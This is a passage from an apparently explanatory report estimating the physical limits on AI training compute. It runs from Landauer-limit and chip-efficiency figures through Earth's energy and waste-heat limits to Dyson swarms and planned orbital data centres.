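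Counting gates gives a higher number. Tye and colleagues discuss an estimate by Hamerly and colleagues that multiplying two 32-bit numbers and adding the result to a running total takes about 1,000 gates. If each gate erases one bit, the minimum energy is 3 × 10^-18 J. The multiplication and addition count as two FLOP, so this comes to 7 × 10^17 FLOP/J. Shorter numbers would need fewer gates and so allow more operations per joule.

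The highest figure, a million erasures per operation, comes from a reader's response to a blog post. *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs* argued that only three orders of magnitude remain, because a transistor in a 2020 chip used 1,175 times the Landauer limit each time it switched. The reader tried to reconcile this with a games console that performs 10^13 FLOP/s on 200 watts. At the Landauer limit, 200 watts would allow about 10^23 erasures a second, or 10^10 for every operation the console performs. The reader guessed that the transistors accounted for three of those ten orders of magnitude and other inefficiency for one, which left six for the number of erasures per operation. The reader thought the resulting million was excessive; it would imply a limit of only 3 × 10^14 FLOP/J.

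At peak speed, an H100 uses 2.5 × 10^8 times the Landauer limit for each 16-bit operation. If a tenth of its 148,000 transistors per operation switch, there are about 15,000 switches, each using 1,175 times the limit. Together they use 1.7 × 10^7 times the limit, and wires, memory and other losses would account for the remaining factor of 14. The H100 is therefore 8.4 orders of magnitude above one erasure per operation, of which about four come from the number of switches, three from the energy of each switch, and one from everything else.

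The blog post's three orders of magnitude come from reducing the energy of each switch. Its argument holds only if engineers never reduce the number of switches per operation or the losses in the wires. Forethought's estimate of six and a half orders assumes that engineers eliminate nearly all of these losses at once.

| Assumption | Precision | Limit (FLOP/J) | Orders above a sustained 10^12 |
|---|---|---|---|
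| Best CMOS chip, Ho and colleagues | 16-bit | 2.9 × 10^14 | 2.5 |
| A million erasures per operation | not stated | 3.5 × 10^14 | 2.5 |
| Best CMOS chip, Ho and colleagues | 4-bit | 4.7 × 10^15 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 gates per multiplication and addition | 32-bit | 7 × 10^17 | 5.8 |
| Ten erasures per operation | 8-bit | 3.5 × 10^19 | 7.5 |

The gaps in the last column are larger than published gaps that start from peak speeds. The column also mixes precisions, and Rubin's own figures suggest that up to 0.9 orders of magnitude in the 4-bit row come from using shorter numbers.

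Analog hardware can multiply without logic gates, so limits based on gate counts need not apply to it. Hamerly and colleagues proposed an optical neural network that multiplies numbers by making light beams interfere. They calculated a theoretical minimum of 5 × 10^-20 J for a multiplication and addition, one-sixtieth of the figure for 1,000 gates. But they estimated that supplying the network's weights electronically would take at least 10^-15 J for each multiplication and addition, which limits the whole system to about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/J, less than the 4-bit CMOS limit. They expected existing technology to improve on that.

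### Why noise raises the cost

A computer has to keep its bits as well as erase them. An energy barrier separates the 0 and 1 states of a memory cell or transistor, and thermal motion sometimes pushes a bit over it. In a simple model, the chance of this is e^(-E/kT) per clock cycle, where E is the barrier's height. A barrier of kT ln 2 gives a chance of one half, so the bit stores no information.

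The H100's 80 billion transistors and 1.83 billion cycles a second give about 1.5 × 10^20 opportunities for error every second, or 5 × 10^27 a year. Limiting errors to about one a year would require an energy barrier of 64 kT, or 2.6 × 10^-19 J. This is about 90 times the Landauer limit and well inside Ho and colleagues' range. Tolerating a million times as many errors would lower the barrier by only a fifth.

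In principle, a computer can erase a bit without losing the whole barrier energy by gradually lowering the barrier, moving the bit to 0 and raising the barrier again, much as the laboratory experiments did. Conventional chips let the charge drain away and lose all its energy. If an operation erased only ten bits but lost 64 kT for each one, the limit would be 4 × 10^17 FLOP/J, nearly two orders of magnitude below Forethought's figure.

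### What cooling gains

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so the minimum energy to erase a bit is 75 times lower at 4 K than at 300 K. On Earth, the energy needed for refrigeration cancels this gain. Moving heat Q from a cold temperature to a warmer one takes work of at least Q × (T_warm ÷ T_cold − 1). Adding Q, the energy the computer itself used, brings the minimum total to Q × T_warm ÷ T_cold. If Q is the minimum for erasing one bit at the cold temperature, k × T_cold × ln 2, the total is k × T_warm × ln 2, which is the Landauer limit at room temperature.

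Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reported on a superconducting memory bit that works at −269 °C (about 4 K) and uses an estimated five times the Landauer limit at that temperature. With a perfect refrigerator, the total energy use, including cooling, would be five times the room-temperature limit. Real refrigerators use more energy, and according to Amir's headline, cooling considerably shrinks the device's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

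Cooling can still help chips that operate far above the limit, because cold transistors leak less and work at lower voltages. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, assumes a drop from 1 volt to 0.4, which would cut switching energy by a factor of six. At 4 K even a perfect refrigerator would multiply the energy bill by 75 and more than wipe out the gain. At 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the multiplier is only 3.9. DARPA, the US military's research agency, is aiming for 25 times the performance per watt at 77 K. If that target excludes refrigeration, a perfect refrigerator would leave a gain of about six, or 0.8 orders of magnitude. (A computer in deep space could radiate its heat straight to colder surroundings, and the calculation above wouldn't apply.)

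Recovering waste heat adds little, because a heat engine running between a chip at 100 °C and a room at 27 °C can turn at most 20% of the heat back into work. *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs* suggests that processing the heat could bring a larger gain, "a factor of a few".

### Computing without erasing

Reversible computing avoids the Landauer limit by keeping enough information to run every step backwards. A Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. Applying the gate again restores the original bits, so the gate erases no information. Such a gate has no known minimum energy use.

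A circuit that keeps its information must also move charge gradually to save energy. In an ordinary chip, the power supply applies the full voltage at once, and the resulting rush of current turns energy into heat. An adiabatic circuit raises and lowers the voltage slowly, so most of the charge's energy flows back to the supply, which stores it for the next cycle. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents software for designing such circuits, explains why they need reversible logic. Charge can flow back only along a conducting path, and the circuit can't open that path if it has discarded the information that controls it. Erasing a bit then dissipates the full switching energy, which is far more than the Landauer limit.

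A reversible circuit saves energy by running more slowly. The energy it loses is roughly inversely proportional to the time it takes per step, so taking ten times as long cuts the loss to about a tenth. It also needs more hardware, because it carries extra bits and must run parts of a calculation backwards to clear them. A designer can't avoid that work by using blank memory indefinitely. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) points out that preparing blank memory also takes energy, which has to be included in the total.

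At current prices, running chips more slowly to save energy would make training more expensive. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. Suppose a developer could halve the energy per operation by running chips at half speed. Doing the same work in the same time would take two chips, at $60,000, and $1,500 of electricity, so the total would rise from $33,000 to $61,500. Reversible computing starts to save money when chips are cheap relative to energy. A thousandfold energy saving that required a thousandfold slowdown would take a thousand times as many chips to finish a run in the same time.

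Existing reversible chips are small demonstrations. Vaire, a London company, tested its Ice River chip in August 2025. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reported energy-recovery factors of 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors, at 500 megahertz. If the factor is the ratio of ordinary to actual energy use, 1.41 corresponds to a 29% saving, which is consistent with the first report and amounts to a gain of 0.15 orders of magnitude in computation per joule.

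Hannah Earley, Vaire's co-founder, told eeNews Europe that the team put most of its effort into Ice River's energy-recycling circuit and kept the logic simple and unoptimised. The chip therefore didn't test what reversible logic could do in an AI processor. A second chip is meant to compete on power, speed and area. Before the August test, Kahn (2025) reported Vaire's claim, not independently verified at the time, that its components could halve the electricity needed for many computations.

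Superconducting circuits lose far less energy per switch. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites an 8-bit adder from 2019 that lost 24 kT per junction, the superconducting counterpart of a transistor. Including the energy that a perfect refrigerator would use to cool the circuit, the total is 24 kT at room temperature, or 10^-19 J. That is still much less than today's transistors lose, but it is within the range that Ho and colleagues think ordinary transistors could eventually reach.

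Scaling up is the unsolved problem. DeBenedictis counts about a dozen research programmes that have built adiabatic CMOS test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to a commercially viable design. He blames the inductors, the coils that store the recycled energy. Even if a reversible version of a one-kilowatt chip loses little power, it still has to move about a kilowatt in and out of its circuits, and ordinary coils waste too much of that at gigahertz speeds.

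To solve this, he proposes a superconducting inductor that stores more energy in less space. He calculates that one layer of these inductors would be enough for a small chip that controls a quantum computer at 4 K and dissipates at most 165 milliwatts. Converting an AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 would take hundreds of layers.

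## How much energy Earth can supply

If efficiency stays at a sustained 10^12 FLOP/J, a year-long training run can grow only by drawing more power. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW. The chips themselves would draw 12 GW at their rated maximum, which Epoch multiplied by 2.5 to cover networking, cooling and other equipment. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) also puts AI's worldwide use in mid-2026 at tens of gigawatts.

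The world uses about a hundred times as much electricity. Demand in 2025 was 31,779 terawatt-hours according to Argus Media, an average of 3.6 × 10^12 W. Primary energy also counts the fuel burned in engines, furnaces and power stations. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) gives the 2025 total as just over 600 exajoules (6 × 10^20 J), an average of 1.9 × 10^13 W.

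Sunlight supplies thousands of times more. According to NASA Earth Observatory, sunlight at the top of the atmosphere averages 340 W/m² over day, night and the whole globe. Clouds and other bright surfaces reflect 29% of that, and the Earth absorbs the rest, 241 W/m². Over the Earth's surface of 5.1 × 10^14 m², this comes to 1.2 × 10^17 W.

Multiplying each figure by the seconds in a year and by 10^12 FLOP/J gives the size of the run it could power:

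| Power source | Power (W) | FLOP in a year | Orders above the reference run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | 3 × 10^10 | 9.5 × 10^29 | 3.3 |
| World electricity, 2025 | 3.6 × 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^32 | 5.4 |
| World primary energy, 2025 | 1.9 × 10^13 | 6 × 10^32 | 6.1 |
| All sunlight the Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10^17 | 3.9 × 10^36 | 9.9 |

The first row is higher than the 2.7 orders calculated earlier from the chips' speed because the installed chips, at 40% utilisation and 30 GW, achieve only about a quarter of 10^12 FLOP/J.

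The primary energy row also overstates the energy available to computers, because chips need electricity and most primary energy is fuel. Fossil fuels supplied 86% of primary energy in 2025, and burning them wastes roughly two thirds of their energy, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source*. If a third of all primary energy reached computers as electricity, the gap would be 5.6 orders of magnitude instead of 6.1.

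Sharma calculates that data centres of every kind used about 0.24% of the world's primary energy in 2024, and concludes that the total energy supply doesn't currently limit machine computation.

### How much sunlight panels could collect

Solar panels on the ground can't collect everything the Earth absorbs, because the atmosphere absorbs 23% of incoming sunlight. The surface absorbs 48%, or about 8.3 × 10^16 W. Land covers 29% of the planet, so its share is roughly 2.4 × 10^16 W. Covering all of it with panels at 20% efficiency, which is typical of commercial panels, would yield 4.8 × 10^15 W and leave no room for farms, forests or cities.

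Covering 5% of Earth's land with solar panels seems closer to a practical maximum, though that is still 7.4 million square kilometres, nearly the area of Australia. The panels would supply 2.4 × 10^14 W, about 13 times humanity's present primary energy use. A year of that power would support a training run 7.2 orders of magnitude larger than the reference run.

Covering more area would raise this total more than improving the panels would. Cells made from a single light-absorbing material can convert at most about a third of sunlight, which would add 0.2 orders of magnitude. Panels on a tenth of the sea would add 1.2 × 10^15 W, five times the land-based supply, if engineers could protect them from storms and salt and people accepted the effects on marine life. Even covering the whole planet with panels at 20% efficiency would yield 1.7 × 10^16 W, or 9.0 orders.

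Other renewable sources don't raise the limit much. Wind and hydropower draw on sunlight that the Earth has already absorbed. Radioactive decay inside the planet releases about 0.074 W/m² (Balbi and Lingam 2024, *Waste Heat and Habitability*), or 4 × 10^13 W in total, twice what humanity uses now.

Solar power is far below these totals but is growing quickly. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) reports that solar panels generated 2,778 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 3.2 × 10^11 W, and that output has been doubling roughly every three years. At that pace, solar output would match that of panels covering 5% of the land in about 29 years.

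### Why added energy runs into a heat limit

Nuclear fusion could supply far more energy than solar panels. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) estimates that the oceans hold 1.6 × 10^31 J in deuterium, a form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could use as fuel. That is about 25 million times the energy in all remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium, and equals the sunlight the Earth absorbs in four million years. Satellites could also collect sunlight that would otherwise miss the Earth and beam the energy down.

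The difficulty with both is heat. A computer turns all the electricity it uses into heat, including the part that does useful work. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (2018) stresses that efficiency can't avoid this, because energy is conserved. An efficient chip does more computation with each joule, but the joule still warms its surroundings. Energy from fusion, fission or fossil fuels therefore adds to the heat the planet receives from the Sun. Power beamed from space does too, as *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) and *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) point out.

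The Earth can lose this extra heat only by radiating it into space. Radiation increases with the fourth power of temperature, so the planet warms until it again emits as much as it takes in. In Balbi and Lingam's simple model,

**warming = T × [(1 + added heat ÷ absorbed sunlight)^(1/4) − 1]**

where T is the average surface temperature, 288 K, and both heat flows are in W/m². Adding 1 W/m² to the 240 or so from sunlight gives a warming of 0.3 K. Over the whole Earth, 1 W/m² is 5.1 × 10^14 W, or 27 times present primary energy use.

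Waste heat from all human activity is now about 0.04 W/m², while greenhouse gases and other human influences on the atmosphere add about 2.7 W/m². Applying the formula to larger amounts of waste heat gives these results:

| Added heat (W/m²) | Total power (W) | Warming (K) | Orders above the reference run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 × 10^14 | 0.3 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 1.0 × 10^16 | 6 | 8.8 |
| 42 | 2.2 × 10^16 | 12 | 9.1 |
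| 172 | 8.8 × 10^16 | 42 | 9.7 |

Balbi and Lingam chose 6 K as a danger threshold because ecological models suggest that a rapid rise of that size could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. Other research they cite finds that a rise of 12 K could make large regions too hot for humans. At 42 K, enough water vapour would reach the upper atmosphere that the planet could gradually lose its oceans. Warming of 42 K would take only 2.2 orders of magnitude more power than a barely noticeable warming.

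The real limits are probably tighter. The model ignores feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds, which traps more heat. For a scenario with 1.2 W/m² of waste heat over the United States and western Europe, it gives 0.36 K of warming, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K. Power stations also release heat. If a fusion plant turned half its energy into electricity, computers would get only half the power in each row, which lowers the limits by another 0.3 orders of magnitude. Satellites would release less waste heat on Earth, because most of the losses in converting sunlight would stay in space.

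Reflecting more sunlight could raise the limit. Offsetting 1 W/m² would require reflecting an extra 0.3% of incoming sunlight. Balbi and Lingam mention particles in the atmosphere and sunshades in space as possible methods. Both carry environmental and political risks and would leave less sunlight for solar panels.

Nachtrieb and Smith set a much looser limit, the point at which waste heat would bring Earth's surface to 100 °C. Their figures imply about 4.4 × 10^17 W, but they seem to have started from about 254 K, roughly Earth's temperature without a greenhouse effect. Starting from 288 K halves the result. People would need to stop increasing their energy use far before reaching either figure.

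### Why solar power usually adds less heat

Most sunlight that reaches the ground turns into heat. A solar panel diverts some of this energy to a computer, which releases it as heat elsewhere. The total heat increases only if the panel reflects less sunlight than the surface it covers.

Balbi and Lingam calculated this effect for perfectly efficient panels that reflect nothing. With the Earth's average reflectivity of 0.3, such panels would add 0.3 watts of heat for each watt of electricity. Real panels need more area per watt, so the extra heat depends on their efficiency:

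**added heat per watt of electricity = (surface reflectivity − panel reflectivity) ÷ panel efficiency**

A solar panel that reflects 10% of sunlight and converts 20% to electricity would add 1.25 watts of heat per watt of electricity on pale desert sand, which reflects 35%. That is more heat than beaming the same power from space would add. On dark ground that also reflects 10%, the panel would add none. Over open water, which reflects even less, it would slightly cool the planet. A large solar build-out could therefore stay well below the heat limit, but not if most of it were in bright deserts.

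### Is AI already close to the heat limit?

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) argues that if computing keeps growing exponentially, thermodynamics and the Earth's finite heat capacity will become AI's main bottleneck in the coming decades, ahead of data and capital. Zhu and Zhu correctly separate solar and wind power, which they call "thermodynamically safe", from fossil fuels and fission, which add new heat, though they don't mention reflectivity when judging solar panels. They give no number for the planet's limit. They also describe the Earth's capacity to shed heat as near its maximum, but radiation has no such maximum and increases as the planet warms.

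AI looks far from the heat limit. Running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would release about 0.00006 W/m², and AI would need 17,000 times as much power to reach 1 W/m². That much power is about 10,000 times what the chips sold in 2026 are likely to need, and at 2026 prices the hardware to use it would cost on the order of a hundred years of world output. Capital would limit AI long before heat did, unless computing became vastly cheaper or the economy vastly larger.

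A second paper, Zhu and Zhu's *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), calculates that warming would reach 1.5 °C in 6.5 years at the Earth's present energy imbalance. This imbalance, the difference between the energy the planet absorbs and the energy it radiates, is about 1.36 W/m², or 2.19 × 10^22 J a year. Warming the planet by 1 °C takes an estimated 4.76 × 10^23 J, so the remaining 0.3 °C would take 1.42 × 10^23 J.

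Heat from computers barely affects this countdown. The paper acknowledges that carbon emissions are the main cause of the imbalance and describes AI's direct heat as minor for now. Greenhouse gases absorb infrared radiation that would otherwise carry heat into space. The 30 GW for AI chips comes to 9.5 × 10^17 J a year, one part in 23,000 of the imbalance. If that power doubled every year, the accumulated heat would bring the deadline forward by about two days.

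Ostrovsky nevertheless suggests that unrestrained AI growth could reduce the countdown to four or five years. To reach the five-year figure, AI would have to release an average of 2 × 10^14 W over those years, eleven times the world's present primary energy use. Starting from 30 GW, its power would have to grow more than ninefold every year. For now, AI affects the climate mainly through the carbon dioxide from its power supply, and Ostrovsky cites an International Energy Agency estimate that all data centres account for less than 1% of global emissions.

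### How growth rates change the date

The time needed to reach any of these levels is

**years = log(target power ÷ present power) ÷ log(1 + yearly growth)**

World energy supply grew 1.7% in 2025. At 2% a year, primary energy use would reach the level of all absorbed sunlight in about 440 years. If it doubled every year, it would get there in under 13. No one expects total energy use to double every year, but Ostrovsky reports that data centres' power needs have been roughly doing so. Nachtrieb and Smith use a slower rate of 15% a year, based on International Energy Agency data. Starting AI at 30 GW gives these times:

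| Level reached | All energy use, growing 2% a year | AI alone, growing 15% a year | AI alone, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present primary energy use | already there | 46 years | 9 years |
| 1 W/m² of added heat | 166 years | 70 years | 14 years |
| All absorbed sunlight | 443 years | 109 years | 22 years |

How long energy use can keep growing also depends on the starting point. Nachtrieb and Smith say that waste heat would reach their boiling limit in 67 years at 15% growth. But they apply the growth rate of data centres to all the energy humanity uses. Starting instead from the 415 terawatt-hours that data centres used in 2024 adds 40 years.

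An earlier forecast went wrong by assuming that fast growth would last. In 1975, the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner proposed limiting warming from waste heat to 1 K, which he estimated would occur at a worldwide power use of 2.1 × 10^15 W. Western economies were then increasing their energy use by about 7% a year, and at that rate the world would have reached his limit around 2050. World energy use has grown by about 2.1% a year since 1964. At 2% a year from today's level, it would reach his limit in about 240 years.

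## How much energy the Sun can supply

Moving computers into space would remove the limit set by warming the Earth and give them access to much more sunlight. The Sun radiates 3.8 × 10^26 W in all directions. The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 W of this, or one part in 2.2 billion.

The Sun emits 1.2 × 10^34 J in a year, enough for a training run of 1.2 × 10^46 FLOP at 10^12 FLOP/J. That is 19.4 orders of magnitude above the reference run and 9.5 orders of magnitude above what all the sunlight the Earth absorbs would allow. Sharma gets the same rate of computation, 3.8 × 10^38 FLOP/s, but regards everything beyond a planet's energy budget as a thought experiment.

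### What a Dyson swarm is

The idea of capturing a star's whole output goes back to the physicist Freeman Dyson. In his 1960 paper *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, he suggested that astronomers look for civilisations that had surrounded their stars with artificial habitats, which would glow in the infrared. He used the solar system as an example to show that the idea wasn't absurd. Jupiter has enough mass for a shell two to three metres thick at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, and taking it apart would use about 10^37 J, or 800 years of the Sun's total output. Industry growing 1% a year would expand by a factor of 10^12 in about 3,000 years. World energy use has grown about 2% a year since the 1960s, and at that rate it would reach the Sun's output in about 1,550 years.

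A rigid shell around the Sun wouldn't survive. According to a reader's commentary on Dyson's paper, the Sun's gravity would put the shell under a pressure of 2.4 × 10^12 N/m², more than twenty times what chemical bonds can bear. The shell would also drift until it hit the Sun, because gravity wouldn't hold it in place. Later designs therefore use a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors in separate orbits.

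Collectors on random orbits sometimes shade one another. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, models the share of light they capture as

**share captured = 1 − e^(−total collector area ÷ area of a sphere at that distance)**

Collectors with the same total area as the sphere would capture 63% of the light, and three times that area would capture 95%. Shading between collectors therefore lowers the limit by at most about 0.2 orders of magnitude if there is enough material for a full sphere.

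### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how to build a swarm from Mercury, which is rich in metal and close to the Sun. A sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance has an area of 4.2 × 10^22 m². Half of Mercury's mass, spread over that area, would come to 3.9 kg/m², or a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg think a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, supported by struts, would be enough.

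Lifting all of Mercury's material out of the planet's gravity would take 1.8 × 10^30 J. That is only 79 minutes of the Sun's output, but the builders would start with almost none of that power. In the plan, machines begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They use the power to mine metal and launch it into orbit, where other machines turn it into collectors that beam more power back.

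Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the captured sunlight reaches Mercury as usable energy, that a tenth of this energy is used to launch material, and that processing the material and placing the collectors takes five years. Launching a kilogram takes nine million joules, so in five years one square metre of collector would supply enough energy to launch the material for nearly 700 more. Six rounds of 700-fold growth would turn the first square kilometre into a complete swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the whole job would take 31 years, with most of the mass leaving Mercury in the last four.

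The exact growth rate matters less than whether the machines can reproduce themselves. If the collector area grew only tenfold every five years, the swarm would still take 83 years to complete. But a self-replicating probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980 would have needed 500 years to make one copy, mainly because it gathered fuel so slowly. If the collectors doubled every 500 years, the swarm would take almost 28,000 years to complete.

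Nobody has built a machine that mines raw material and makes complete copies of itself. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that machines can eventually do any task people can, and they cite a 1980 NASA design for a self-replicating factory on the Moon. Ellery's *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022) is even more confident, while Marinko's *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) is sceptical. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* questions the claim that enough highly capable AI workers could build technologies of this kind within a couple of years. It finds it plausible that automating AI research would make AI much better very quickly, but is unsure whether a shortage of good workers is the main obstacle to everything else.

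### Would Mercury melt?

Heat is a more concrete objection to the 31-year schedule. Near the end of the job, a large share of the Sun's output would go to Mercury. The blogger thequantummilkman calculated in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that if the Sun's entire output turned into heat there, the planet's surface would have to reach 97,000 K to radiate it away. The most heat-resistant material known melts at about 4,000 K, and Mercury's rock and metal melt at around 2,000 K.

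Limiting Mercury's surface temperature also limits the power that can be used to take the planet apart, because at 2,000 K it can radiate only 6.7 × 10^19 W. If each joule used for lifting released one joule of heat, as the blogger assumes, the work would take about 850 years at that temperature and 53 years at 4,000 K. If a tenth of the energy goes into launching, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, each joule of lifting could release up to nine joules of heat, making both times up to nine times as long.

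Thinner collectors would avoid most of this problem. A film of iron a thousandth of a millimetre thick weighs about 8 grams per square metre, so the film for the whole swarm would need only a thousandth of Mercury's mass, plus the mass of the struts. Launching the film takes about 3 × 10^27 J. Even with the surface kept at or below 1,000 K, this would take 23 years if each joule of lifting produced one joule of heat, or about 200 years if it produced nine. The builders could also mine asteroids, which have weaker gravity and more surface area for their mass. thequantummilkman cites a mass of 2.4 × 10^21 kg for the asteroid belt, about seven times what the film needs.

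So the heat objection seems to rule out dismantling all of Mercury in 31 years, but not building the swarm. Conversion losses also reduce the total. If a third of the Sun's output reached the computers, the gap would shrink from 19.4 orders of magnitude to 18.9.

### How large the radiators must be

A swarm has to shed energy as fast as it collects it. Wright notes that a star's output is so large that a swarm trying to store it would soon heat up and fly apart. In space, heat can leave only as radiation, and the area this takes is

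**radiator area = power ÷ (5.67 × 10^-8 × temperature⁴)**

with power in watts and temperature in kelvin. At 300 K each square metre radiates 459 W, so the Sun's whole output needs 8.3 × 10^23 m². A sphere of that area has a radius 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. A complete sphere at the Earth's distance would settle at 393 K (120 °C), and one at Mercury's distance at about 630 K. Ordinary chips would fail at the second temperature, so computers like today's would have to sit farther out than Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors.

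Unlike on Earth, a computer near the Landauer limit can gain from running colder in space, because it can radiate directly to the cold sky and needs no refrigerator. The cost is radiator area:

| Radiator temperature (K) | Area (m²) | Radius of the sphere (Earth–Sun distances) | Erasures per joule, relative to 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 8.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 100 | 6.7 × 10^25 | 15 | 3 |
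| 30 | 8.3 × 10^27 | 170 | 10 |
| 10 | 6.7 × 10^29 | 1,500 | 30 |

Lowering the temperature from 300 K to 30 K allows ten times as much computation but requires 10,000 times the radiating area. An iron radiator of that size would have about eleven times the mass of the Earth, even if it were only a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Wright expresses the same relationship in terms of mass and finds that doubling the material in a large sphere increases its computing rate by only about 20%. A larger sphere also has slower communication, since, as Sandberg pointed out in 1999, spreading out a computer makes it easier to cool but increases signal delays.

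The microwave radiation that fills space has a temperature of 2.7 K, so radiators can't usefully get any colder than that today. A sphere at that temperature would have a radius of about a third of a light-year. (The commentary on Dyson's paper gives 328 light-years, but its formula yields 0.328.) Running at 2.7 K instead of 300 K would gain at most two orders of magnitude.

The universe will get colder as it expands. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković estimate that a civilisation could multiply its total computation by 10^30 by saving its energy for the far future. Waiting doesn't raise the limit for a one-year run today, and a swarm can't store the sunlight it collects while it waits.

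### Whether nested shells help

The best-known design for a computer powered by a whole star has several nested shells. Bradbury (1997), in *Matrioshka Brains*, which he described as unreviewed work in progress, named it after Russian nesting dolls. The innermost shell is hot and runs on sunlight, and each shell outside it runs on the waste heat of the one before. In *Reversible computing & MBrains*, a 1999 mailing-list post, Bradbury wrote that the outermost shell would be close to the temperature of the microwave background. He also suggested making the layers from different materials so that each could orbit as near the star as possible without melting. Another post from that year, *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, claimed that nesting could raise the use of a star's energy from about 30% to 80–90%.

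Wright found that nesting adds nothing for computers at the Landauer limit. For a single shell at temperature T around a star at temperature T*, the number of erasures per second is

**rate = (4/3) × L ÷ (k ln 2) × (1/T − 1/T*)**

where L is the star's output in watts and k is Boltzmann's constant. The factor of 4/3 comes from the way radiation carries entropy. With two shells, the inner one contributes (1/T₁ − 1/T*) and the outer one (1/T₂ − 1/T₁). The 1/T₁ terms cancel when the two are added, which leaves exactly what the outer shell could have done alone. With less-than-perfect engines, an inner shell makes the total worse.

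Nesting can help when computers work far above the Landauer limit, as today's do. In that case the number of operations depends on the electricity available rather than on the temperature at which heat leaves, and the shells can use the same energy more than once. A computer on the inner shell turns electricity back into heat, and an engine on the next shell can turn part of that heat into electricity again. The electricity available to each shell is at most

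**electricity = L × (1 − shell temperature ÷ temperature of the source inside it)**

For a star at 6,000 K, a single shell at 300 K gets 0.95 L. In Wright's example, five shells at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K get 3.56 L in total, and an infinite number of shells between 1,000 K and 10 K would get about 5.4 L. Energy is still conserved, because the star's output passes through every shell and leaves the last one as heat.

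Five shells gain a factor of 3.7 (0.6 orders of magnitude) over the single shell, and an infinite number gain less than 0.8 orders of magnitude. The outermost shell alone would need about 800,000 times the radiator area of a shell at 300 K. Adding a 1,000 K shell inside the 300 K one, by contrast, raises the total to 1.53 L with little extra area, but only if the computers in it can work at 1,000 K.

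Wright advises a civilisation with little material to put its collectors as close to the star as they can survive, because stronger sunlight helps more than better cooling.

### What is in orbit in 2026

Wright estimates that all the solar panels in Earth orbit in 2023 had an area of about 0.1 km². At 20% efficiency they would generate 27 MW, roughly the average power the reference run would use if it were spread over a year.

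The computers in orbit are still small experiments. On 1 October 2026, a SpaceX rocket carried up a Google satellite with four TPUs, which researchers are using to test how the chips hold up in space, according to Newcomer's *The New Space Race*. The rocket also carried Reason-1, a satellite from the start-up Cowboy Space that is meant to beam solar power to Earth by laser. Another start-up, Starcloud, raised $250 million in August for orbital data centres (Deutscher, 2026, *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit*).

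Planned systems are much larger. In June 2026 SpaceX showed a design for AI1, a 150 kW satellite, though Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) called its economics unproven. Cowboy Space wants to turn the upper stages of its rockets into one-megawatt data centres. The Vanguard USA's *Cowboy Space unveils Big Iron orbital AI data center rocket* (2026) reports a target of 2028 for the first flight and says the company has applied for permission to operate up to 20,000 satellites.

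On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licensed SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, a system called Starmind. According to Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*, each satellite would supply its computers with 175 kW on average. SpaceX must have the first in orbit by 2033 and all of them by November 2040. Amazon, the American Astronomical Society and others asked the FCC to refuse the licence, but it rejected their objections and said that commercial viability was outside its remit.

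| System | Power | Status | Orders below the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Starmind satellite | 175 kW | First launches expected in 2027 | 21.3 |
| One Cowboy Space satellite | 1 MW | First flight planned for 2028 | 20.6 |
| All solar panels in Earth orbit | about 27 MW | In orbit by 2023 | 19.1 |
| Cowboy Space's full constellation | 20 GW | Awaiting a licence | 16.3 |
| Starmind's full constellation | 175 GW | Licensed, due by 2040 | 15.3 |

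A complete Starmind would use about six times as much power as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. At 10^12 FLOP/J, it would perform 5.5 × 10^30 FLOP in a year, four orders of magnitude more than the reference run.

Cooling looks manageable at this scale. *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (Saxena, 2026) cites 13,000 square feet of radiator per megawatt, or about 1,200 m². That is 830 W/m², which a panel radiating from both sides can emit at about 20 °C.

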